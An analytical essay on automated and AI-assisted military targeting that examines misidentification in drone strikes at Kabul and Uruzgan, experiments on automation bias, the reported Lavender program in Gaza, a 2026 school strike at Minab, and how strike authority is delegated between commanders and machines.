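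A voice is more closely tied to a person, but a voice match only shows who is speaking on a call while the call lasts. The crew must still work out which of the men on the screen is talking. A car is the least reliable way to identify someone, because anybody with the keys can drive it. Descriptions of cars also often fit many vehicles. Thousands of cars in Kabul match "a white Toyota Corolla", though a more specific description, such as "a blue pickup with a dented left door", may match only one vehicle in a district.

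In *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis on mistaken attacks, Marchant (2019) treats phone tracking as part of a dangerous over-reliance on technology in intelligence work. She also asks whether call records can prove that someone belongs to an armed group. Call records are weaker evidence of membership than of location, because fighters also get calls from their families.

Even when a strike targets a named person, the military may not know afterward whom it killed. In 2023, according to Airwars, an American strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, along with his sheep. An American official later admitted that the military was "no longer confident" it had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure, and in 2024 Central Command acknowledged that it had hit the wrong man. It has not said publicly what evidence it used to identify him as the target, so outsiders can't tell whether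 a machine would have avoided the mistake.

Armed groups deliberately make identification harder by wearing civilian clothes, hiding weapons, setting out decoys and sharing phones and cars. Researchers have shown that small changes in an object's appearance can make an image classifier mislabel it. Informants can deceive too, as when one with a grudge reports his rival as a bomb-builder. Expecting deception can also cause mistakes, because a crew who believe that their target is trying to look innocent may stop treating innocent behaviour as evidence of innocence.

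### Recognising a rifle and judging a man

Better cameras and larger training sets will make it easier to tell a rifle from a rake, but not to tell whether the man holding the rifle is a lawful target. In many places where these strikes happen, herders and shopkeepers keep guns against thieves. A program that found every rifle in Haddan's district without a mistake would list gun owners, and someone would still have to work out which of them were fighting.

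Software has trouble detecting surrender and injury, which legally protect a fighter but leave his face unchanged. It could look for raised hands, but people also raise their hands to shade their eyes, and a badly wounded man and a marksman can both lie flat and still. Marchant's working hypothesis is that nobody will be able to program a system to comply with the law until states are clearer about the verification they require. That seems right for legal status, because nobody can collect correctly labelled examples of "lawful target" while governments disagree about who is one.

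### How people misread the same picture

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in a way that supports what one already believes. It does its harm through many small judgements, and a little arithmetic shows how. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new observation should change them like this:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if he is a bomber ÷ chance of seeing this if he is not).**

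Analysts watch a man carefully load a box into a car. A bomber would very probably handle the box that way, and so would someone carrying a laptop or a full water can. The ratio of these two probabilities determines how much the odds that he is a bomber should change. Since they are nearly equal, the odds should hardly change. An analyst who asks only whether a bomber would do this ignores how likely other people are to do the same.

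Suppose the analysts begin with a 1% chance that the driver is a bomber and make ten such observations. If each observation really multiplies the odds by 1.1, the chance stays below 3%. If the analysts treat each one as doubling the odds, their estimate rises to 91%. None of the ten judgements looks outrageous by itself, but the errors compound, so longer surveillance makes the estimate worse.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

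On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Soon afterwards, the strike cell, the team in charge of the drones, received more than 60 reports of further threats in a day and a half, some of them conflicting. General Kenneth McKenzie, then commander of U.S. Central Command, said at a briefing that a white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in these reports (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Intelligence also suggested that planners from the Islamic State's Afghan branch were using a particular compound, and as many as six Reaper drones watched it on the morning of 29 August.

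A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer with an American aid group. Drones followed him for eight hours as he made his rounds. At 4:51 in the afternoon he backed into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit the car.

Through a lawsuit, the *New York Times* obtained 66 pages of Central Command's investigation, which show both what the analysts saw and how they interpreted it. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) compares these pages with the newspaper's interviews with Ahmadi's colleagues and family.

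| What the analysts saw | What they inferred | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at the suspect compound | The car in the threat reports | Ahmadi at the home of his boss |
| A man handing over a bag there | A link to the airport bombing, in which the attacker used a computer bag | His employer's laptop |
| Men loading packages with care | Explosives | Canisters of water for his family; no evidence of explosives |
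| An "erratic route" | A driver avoiding surveillance | A man taking colleagues to and from work |

The detail about the computer bag comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of a briefing by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who led a second investigation. Coincidence also contributed to the misidentification. At about the time the men were unloading bags and jugs, the military learned that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. A man closed the courtyard gate behind the car, and an official took that as a sign that he was part of the plot.

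The strike cell had, or could have had, contrary evidence. Shortly before the launch, new intelligence indicated that the attack on the airport had been delayed until the next day, but the team feared losing the car. Said found that careful study of the video shows signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. McKenzie described "a few partially obscured forms" moving there. The CIA had its own drone over the car and, according to Khan, observed children, possibly inside the car, moments before the impact. The military pages she obtained don't mention this.

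The missile killed Ahmadi, his cousin Naser and three of Ahmadi's children, aged 20, 16 and 10. It also killed five younger children, aged two to seven, whom the Center for Civilians in Conflict names as Arwin, Benyamin, Hayat, Malika and Somaya. Witnesses took a large second burst of fire for exploding bombs, which seemed to confirm the original belief, but later analysis found that the cause was most probably a propane tank. Six of nine witnesses told investigators that they had learned immediately after the strike that civilians might be among the dead. One recalled hearing about 25 minutes later that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard", according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs still called it "righteous".

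Said interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he blamed execution errors "combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and found no violation of the law of war. He told reporters that the failure probably came in linking the intelligence to one particular house and car. In September, McKenzie had still insisted that the compound belonged to the Islamic State, citing rockets launched from there the day after the strike. But Khan's pages put the launch site about 200 metres away, and the *Times* traced the rockets to another white Toyota. This evidence fits Said's explanation better, and the threat report may well have correctly described a different white car.

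Human Rights Watch (2021) rejected the legal finding and saw compelling evidence that the team had failed to take all feasible steps to verify the target. The objection is strong, although the full report is secret and, as The Intercept (2021) noted, Said did not disclose the specific intelligence. McKenzie said both that the strike "was not a rushed strike" and that his forces lacked the time to study the target's habits. They had eight hours to study the car and two minutes to study the courtyard, and they had just heard that the attack might be a day away.

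Automation might have helped most in those two minutes. Analysts who reviewed the footage frame by frame concluded within three hours that the strike had killed three children, and Said found signs of a child in the video from before the launch. A program that detects people could have flagged the moving forms at once. Nobody has published a test of such a program on this footage, so it is unknown whether it would have detected half-hidden figures. Any warning would also have had to reach the strike cell, whose supporting teams could add context only through a secure chat. A simple link between the CIA's video and the military's might have helped more than any classifier.

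The mistakes of the preceding eight hours look much harder to prevent with automation. A vehicle classifier would have correctly reported a white Corolla with high confidence. No camera could see into the packages. A program trained to score suspicious behaviour would probably have been given the same list of signs that the analysts used, such as a visit to the compound and a winding route. It could have done better if its designers had also recorded how ordinary drivers in Kabul spend their days, because it could then have estimated how often innocent drivers show those signs, which is the second probability in the formula and the one analysts forget. This is plausible, but no public evidence shows that such a system existed or would have worked.

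### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

The Kabul team had no soldiers near the car. In Uruzgan province, eleven years earlier, American special forces and Afghan troops were on the ground in the village of Khod when aircrew noticed three vehicles some distance away. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians from poor villages in the neighbouring province of Daikundi. The ground commander believed they were insurgents trying to outflank him.

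A gunship watched the vehicles first. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which closely follows the investigation's transcripts, quotes the soldier directing the aircraft as saying "We really need PID" (positive identification), which he needed "to start dropping". At 5:34 the gunship left because it was short of fuel, and a single Predator drone remained. Its crew was in Nevada, and analysts in Florida watched the same video. The crew tracked the vehicles for about three and a half hours in all before helicopters attacked.

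The exact death toll is uncertain. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while Holder's *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (2021) puts the number of dead at 16 or more. The helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, suggesting that women were present, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. Video from the drone also showed women and children.

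Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that observers had described adult men "moving tactically" and apparently standing guard when the vehicles stopped. The Predator crew missed the women. They noticed two children nearby, but their reports led the ground force to believe that the vehicles held only armed men of military age. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes McHale as calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He concluded that they had ignored or played down any sign that the convoy was not an attacking force.

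He also faulted the command posts above the ground commander, which should have analysed the drone reports but failed to, and then waited about twelve hours to report the likely civilian deaths. The ground commander had shown patience, but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading. Four officers received reprimands and two junior officers milder admonishments.

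Holder draws a different lesson from the transcripts. Before the team could lawfully fire, they had to establish three things: weapons on board, "military aged males", and movement that counted as tactical. Holder argues that they had decided a strike was desirable and then treated these as requirements to satisfy, so nobody seriously asked whether the people might be ordinary travellers. In his reading, the team explained away the possible women and children because their presence could have ruled out a strike. He does not accuse anyone of knowingly attacking civilians.

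McHale partly blames the disaster on a bad crew, while Holder thinks it was close to normal practice, since the investigators treated much of the conduct as unremarkable. Holder concedes that he has only one case and nothing to compare it with. Still, the number of separate teams that went along with the mistake supports his view, and so does the controller's plea for PID. The PID requirement was meant to slow the attack, but everyone had come to treat PID as something to obtain.

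Uruzgan is therefore a poor argument for simply adding recognition software. A program given the label "military-aged male" would have repeated the crew's central error, because the label itself groups farmers with fighters. The label "tactical movement" would be no better, since men standing around a stopped truck may be guarding it or stretching their legs. A crew eager to find weapons can also lower a rifle detector's threshold until it reports some.

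Some of the errors were of a kind that computers easily prevent, though. Plotting three vehicles on a map and calculating their direction takes no artificial intelligence, and it would have cleared up part of what the commander didn't understand. A shared record could have kept the sighting of children attached to the target, visible to everyone, until somebody gave a reason for removing it. A program that counted people and estimated their heights might have cast doubt on the claim that the vehicles held only men, although height estimated from a steep angle is weak evidence. These are all reconstructions after the fact. McHale's findings show that information got lost between people, which is fair evidence that a shared record was needed, but they don't show that people would have heeded it.

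### How often misidentification harms civilians

The most useful public figures on how often misidentification harms civilians come from an investigation that Khan published in The New York Times in December 2021. She obtained the military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian harm, mostly from the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and visited about 100 of the sites. By the military's account, misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases. At the sites she visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured.

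These figures imply that an incident involving misidentification harmed more than twice as many people as one without it. That makes sense, because in those incidents the attackers aim the weapon at the victims instead of at somebody near them. Neither sample is random, because the military's files cover only allegations it received, and a reporter can visit only places she can reach and where survivors will talk.

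The gap between 4% and 17% may be partly due to how the military investigates. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study of errors in American counterterrorism strikes, criticises investigators for relying too heavily on inadequate video. An investigator who watches the crew's recording may well repeat the crew's mistake. In Kabul, where reporters could reach the house and interview the family, the official account stood for less than three weeks.

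The categories also overlap, so percentages can make them look more distinct than they are. *Mistakes in War* separates misidentifying the target from failing to detect civilians nearby, and from secondary explosions, people who enter the area after the weapon is in the air, and wrong estimates of the expected harm. The Kabul strike belongs in at least the first two categories, so its classification depends on who records it. When the *Times* asked Central Command about its findings, a spokesman blamed mistakes on "incomplete information or misinterpretation of the information available". Better sensors can make information more complete, but misinterpretation was the main cause of the mistakes in both Kabul and Uruzgan.

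Even by Khan's higher figure, a system that prevented every misidentification at the sites she visited, but changed nothing else, would have spared just under a third of the victims.

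## Whether a human check catches the machine's mistakes

Armed forces that use targeting software usually answer worries about its errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said this about the American war with Iran, as the moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations panel noted, and the Israeli military says it about Gaza. But in Kabul and Uruzgan people themselves misread the pictures, so a human decision helps only if the person does something that could expose the software's mistake.

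### Approving a match and verifying it

Suppose software matches the driver of the blue pickup to Haddan with a score of 97%, and an officer has to accept or reject the match. If the officer looks at the score and the video frame behind it, sees nothing wrong and accepts, the officer has approved the match without verifying it. To verify it, the officer has to check it in a way that could give a different answer. For example, the officer could ask a source in the town to say where Haddan is this morning. If the source replies that Haddan left for the coast yesterday, the officer has probably caught an error.

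An officer verifying the software's result needs evidence that the software has not already used, because rechecking the same phone records adds little, whether an officer or a second program does it. The officer also needs enough time, since reaching a source takes longer than glancing at a picture, and must know both the district and how the software tends to fail. The software's result should come with an account of its uncertainty, including how old the data are and what evidence points the other way. Without that information, the officer can't tell which names on a list need a closer look.

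Finally, the officer has to be free to refuse. If only rejections require a written justification, or if a commander counts the targets approved each day, a tired officer will tend to approve. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make up for missing another. An experienced officer with an hour to spare and full authority to refuse, but who can see only the software's frame, could still easily approve a strike on the cousin.

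Suppose 100 recommendations contain 10 errors. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 2, while a reviewer who catches 10% leaves 9. If neither rejects any correct recommendations, about 2% of the strikes the first reviewer approves are mistaken, compared with about 9% for the second, though in both cases the force could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike. To meet the 95% threshold from the earlier examples, a reviewer would have to catch at least six of the ten errors.

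At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 180 recommendations in an hour, and about 18 of them would be errors at the same 10 percent error rate. If verifying each recommendation took half an hour, all 180 would take 90 hours, so a force that wanted to verify everything at the same pace would need 90 times as many reviewers.

The share of errors caught can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Rejecting good automated advice, a habit psychologists call algorithm aversion, can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The opposite failure occurred in 2003, when faults in the automatic tracking and friend-or-foe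 systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

### An experiment with random advice

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, sometimes even when other information contradicts it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control the system. The most direct test of this bias in decisions to kill is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024).

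Participants acted as a drone operator in 12 trials. In each, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one photograph again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had the robot tell participants that it could be wrong, but did not reveal that its opinions were random and that it would disagree with them half the time whether or not they were right.

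The researchers ran this experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and again with 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. Both groups reversed their decisions about whether to fire about as often. The students were right in 72.1% of trials before hearing the robot and 53.8% after it disagreed. Among the online participants, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

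The robot's agreement also did harm, though less obviously. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement provided no information. An officer whose software confirms his hunch could become more confident in the same way and mistake that confidence for verification.

Giving way to the robot made sense given what the participants believed. They were only about 55% confident at first, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Somebody who thinks a partner is the better judge should usually give way when they disagree. The participants were wrong to think the robot was better, but they had little chance to find this out because they never learned which answers were right. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student in four or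 five of the 12 trials, and the random robot disagreed in six, so hardly anyone could have told the two apart by how often they disagreed.

The participants could not recheck the photograph either, because the symbol had gone. The experiment therefore measures how much people defer to a machine when they cannot verify its answer, so it is most relevant to a reviewer who gets a name and a score but no raw evidence. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. One mildly reassuring result is that participants deferred less often when they had first judged the people on the ground to be civilians.

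### Nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then heard advice that the researchers described as coming from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

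Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's own answer, so it is not directly comparable with the much higher rates in the robot experiment. If the advice disagreed with participants about half the time, and few people abandoned an answer that the adviser had endorsed, then participants changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

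People with some background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after an algorithm's advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But changing an answer is an error only if the advice is wrong, so these figures are better evidence of who follows the algorithm than of who makes mistakes.

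They defended the use of ordinary adults by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification and that there was no reason to expect those personnel to behave differently. In May 2025, they and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

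The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues give the rates as 14% and 23% in their summary statistics, but as 6.5% and 11.6% in their discussion. These figures conflict, though in both sets the cadets' rate is roughly 60% of the public's. The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, the young civilians followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 9% of trials.

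Kahn and colleagues tentatively suggest that military education and exposure to AI make people better judges of when to trust it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. In the untimed practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, about what they would have got by guessing. People who can do a task need advice less, and in the nine-country survey too, participants with perfect practice scores deferred to the advice less often. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI chatbots became common in that time. If skill explains most of the gap, a military would gain more from training reviewers to identify targets than from teaching them about AI.

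### From the experiments to a targeting cell

Cadets are future officers, not targeting analysts, and a survey puts no lives at risk. Professionals may have hours instead of seconds, colleagues to consult and video to replay, which should make them better at catching errors than the participants were.

Other differences point the opposite way. In both experiments, people made their own judgement before hearing the advice, whereas a reviewer of machine-generated targets normally sees the recommendation before forming an independent opinion. Holbrook and colleagues propose having people deliberate before they see the AI's advice to reduce overtrust, so the experiments partly included a protection that a targeting cell may lack.

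The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, and a military would not knowingly use software that bad. Better software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose that software makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations and a wary reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving 2. If developers cut the errors to 2 and the reviewer relaxes and catches only 10%, an average of 1.8 remain, so the strikes are hardly any safer even though the software makes one-fifth as many errors. These catch rates are invented, but they show why nobody can assume that a reviewer's performance will stay the same when the software improves.

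The experiments are good evidence that people defer to a machine when they lack the information or skill to judge for themselves, but they can't show how often officers in a real targeting cell let errors through.

### Lavender

The most detailed account of such a cell is Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. It describes an Israeli program, also called Lavender, that was used in Gaza after the war there began in October 2023. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. By their account, the program rated people by how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *‘Lavender’* reports that the program was meant to mark all suspected members, including junior ones, as potential targets, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians during the first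 weeks of the war.

According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and described normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The army reportedly knew that the program made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, and that it occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militants.

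Checking that the target is a man catches only the errors in which the program has marked a woman. If one of the ten errors in 100 recommendations is a woman, the officer catches that one and misses the other nine. A male teacher or policeman mistaken for a fighter would pass the check, and so would a fighter's brother. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, the program would have marked about 3,700 of those people wrongly.

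The Israeli military disputes much of this. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) reports that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military said that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Sumability's summary of news coverage, *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, reports that the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that it reviews targets carefully before strikes. This denial may depend on what "identify" means, because an army could say that a program identifies nobody if it only lists suspects for officers to confirm.

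The program's existence and Israeli intelligence officers' use of AI are therefore well established. The claims about the size of the list, the error rate and the content of the review depend on the unnamed officers' accounts, and the 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his or her own practice. +972 shared its accounts with the *Guardian* (Fortune, 2024), so the two outlets' reports do not independently confirm each other. It is also unclear what the army counted as an error. If it checked Lavender's choices against the same intelligence Lavender had used, the true error rate could be higher.

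Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted under the rules of engagement. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a commander who accepts that one name in ten will be wrong has little reason to make officers spend an hour on each. On that reading, the brief review was a policy, and blaming the officers for automation bias would overlook the people who set that policy.

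### The Iran war and the school at Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is evidence about how people check computer-assisted target lists at great speed. Because it was a war between states, it is not evidence about how certain an attacker must be of a named man's identity under counterterrorism rules.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March they had hit 5,500 and Israel had hit 3,400, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper cites five people familiar with the matter who said both militaries were using Maven. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave roughly 86 seconds for each decision, but this is the average interval between strikes, and nobody has published how long the reviews took. If fifty teams had worked in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per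 target, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

The strike on the school at Minab, on the first day, shows the checking more clearly. Counts of the dead range from 157, reported by a United Nations fact-finding mission, to 175 or more, reported by Iranian authorities, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Some of the facts do not depend on unnamed officials. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school also had its own website.

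Accounts of the military's side come mainly from officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. They largely agree that American databases still listed the site as a military facility, and that Central Command created the site's coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports the same two failures.

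AI's role is much less certain. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to the Arms Control Association. Former officials said the same in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Bloomberg later reported, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, that investigators thought some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

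These accounts can all be true. People let the record go out of date, and people may also have assumed the software would notice. If the reports are right, the staff were relying on a check that the vendor says it was never responsible for. Kahn and colleagues would class this as an error of omission, in which users fail to act because the automation raised no alert. Holbrook's experiment and the aircraft studies tested errors in which people act on bad advice, so they may not show how often an officer overlooks a problem because the screen gives no warning.

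Reports also differ about what Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that the military used with Maven, did. Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Any legal draft based on the outdated record would have described a lawful attack on a naval facility, giving a reviewer another reassuring document with the same mistake. No public evidence shows that this happened at Minab.

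As late as 23 October 2026, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved, while relaying Bloomberg's claim that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would be true even if the person had approved the coordinates without looking at a recent photograph. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Its report is not binding, and Washington denies the accusation, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

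Speed probably made the error harder to catch. Officials cited by Bloomberg said the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and they also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. But the military had years to correct the record before that order. Semafor observes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones. Extra time would have helped only if they had used it to check a current image, and even a brief look at one might have shown them a playground.

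Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lawfare argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. Minab fits that argument quite well, because a simple program without AI could have flagged every target whose record nobody had reviewed for a year, though somebody would still have had to look at the flagged targets.

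### Testing the reviewers

Software could also do some of the checking. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and look for reasons to disqualify them, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. War on the Rocks proposes going further, with an AI system that continuously argues against each recommendation. This could help a great deal if the second system searches other sources, such as recent images and public websites, because a system that reads only the database that produced the recommendation will miss the errors in it.

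Governments have so far relied heavily on training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that asks them to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point study suggests that training may help, but it can't separate the effect of training from the cadets' skill. No military appears to have published how many errors its trained reviewers catch.

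A force could measure how often its reviewers catch the machine's mistakes without waiting for one to cause a disaster. Airport security managers insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags and record how many the screeners notice. A targeting staff could likewise plant false recommendations among the real ones, if it could reliably remove them before anyone acted on them. The test would need a fair number of cases. If a reviewer caught 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%.

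Existing records would show the worst failures of human review. If software is known to be wrong in about 10 of every 100 recommendations, and a reviewer rejects only one of them, then the reviewer is approving about nine wrong recommendations in every 100, even if nobody can say which ones.

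## How authority over a single strike passes between people and machines

A machine can take over the work of finding and identifying targets while people keep, at least formally, the power to decide on each strike and the responsibility for the result. For example, an officer who approves 180 software recommendations an hour may refuse any of them and will have to answer for the ones that go wrong, even though software did nearly all the work.

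### Tasks, authority and responsibility

In the strike on Haddan, analysts watch the house, a pilot flies the drone and a sensor operator keeps the camera on the pickup. The commander might do none of these tasks, but nobody may fire without the commander's order. This power over one particular strike is called discrete strike authority, and it is narrower than the President's power to approve a campaign or a class of targets. Responsibility means having to answer for what happened, whether to a superior, an investigator or a court, and people without strike authority can bear it too. After the Uruzgan attack, investigators blamed the Predator crew for their reporting, though the crew had not ordered the attack.

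Legal duties fall only on people, so "authority" needs a practical meaning when applied to a machine. A machine holds authority over part of a strike decision when its output takes effect without a person having to accept it. Software that compares the driver's face with Haddan's is performing a task, and it also holds authority over whether the faces match if a match releases the missile without a person having to accept it.

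Responsibility does not move to the machine in either case, since nobody can reprimand or imprison a program. Some philosophers worry that nobody is then responsible, because the commander can say that the software had passed its tests, the developer that it met the specification, and the people who supplied the data that they never saw the strike. Palantir said after Minab that it was not responsible for the underlying intelligence, which is an early example of how such a chain of denials can form.

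This worry has some basis but is easy to overstate. A state answers for what its forces do with any weapon, and a commander answers for choosing to use this software in this town. Criminal liability is harder to establish, because the doctrine of command responsibility applies when a superior knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, and a program cannot commit a crime. But honest mistakes by people seldom lead to prosecution either, and the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war in the Kabul strike. The larger practical problem is that it would be harder to find out what happened. The inspector general could question 29 people under oath about what they thought they had seen, but someone investigating a classifier's decision would have only the inputs and scores that somebody had arranged to keep.

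### How commanders delegate a strike

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes Australian doctrine as its model. That doctrine gives a commander authority, responsibility and accountability, and expects the commander to use them to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower than command, and means authority over part of what a subordinate unit does. Most Western armies also say they follow "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the intended result. Subordinates then work out how to achieve that result, and use their initiative when the plan no longer fits.

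Armed forces set tighter limits than that when they delegate strikes on named people. Suppose a general's written order allows a colonel to approve a strike on Haddan, within one district, for the next 14 days, if the crew have positively identified him and the staff expect no civilian deaths. The colonel cannot use the order against another bomb-maker, and can pass this authority to a captain only if the order allows it. If children come out of the house next door, the strike no longer meets the conditions, so the colonel must wait or refer the decision to the general. Commonly, a more senior officer also decides when expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. Presidential rules set how far down the chain of command this authority may go.

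The general can take the authority back at any time, narrow it, or let it lapse on the fifteenth day. The general remains responsible after handing it over, and that responsibility now covers the choice of colonel, the wording of the order and the supervision afterwards. Even without instructions to do so, a colonel who hears that Haddan has quit the group can stop and call the general, and has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order.

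### What survives when the recipient is a machine

Limits on a strike can be handed from people to a machine reliably if a sensor can measure them. A device can check its position and clock many times a second, and it has no eagerness to make it stretch a boundary, as the team in Uruzgan seems to have stretched its evidence. Limits that need judgement can be handed over only if somebody can replace them with something measurable. "No expected civilian deaths" might become "no person detected within 40 metres of the pickup", but the new rule could permit a strike that the original would forbid if children are under a roof where the sensor can't detect them.

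Hepworth and colleagues mark several principles of mission command "Yes and No" for machines, because the answer depends on the machine's role and the people around it. Trust can partly extend to machines, since Australian doctrine bases it on competence at the assigned task, which a force can test. Shared understanding is more doubtful, because a matching program has only the target profile, while the colonel knows why the general wants Haddan dead and may realise that killing him would no longer serve that purpose.

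Hepworth and colleagues argue that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They propose that people command machines instead. This makes sense for a robot that carries supplies or searches for survivors, but it suits the strike on Haddan badly, because a general would not want a device over a market town to improvise. The only helpful initiative there would be to stop when something looks wrong, which requires noticing things that nobody thought to put in the profile.

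The general can withdraw the colonel's authority by phone, but a device without a working radio will carry on until its time runs out. A software error is present in every device running the same version, so the general would have to withdraw authority from all of them, whereas one colonel's bad judgement affects only the strikes that colonel approves.

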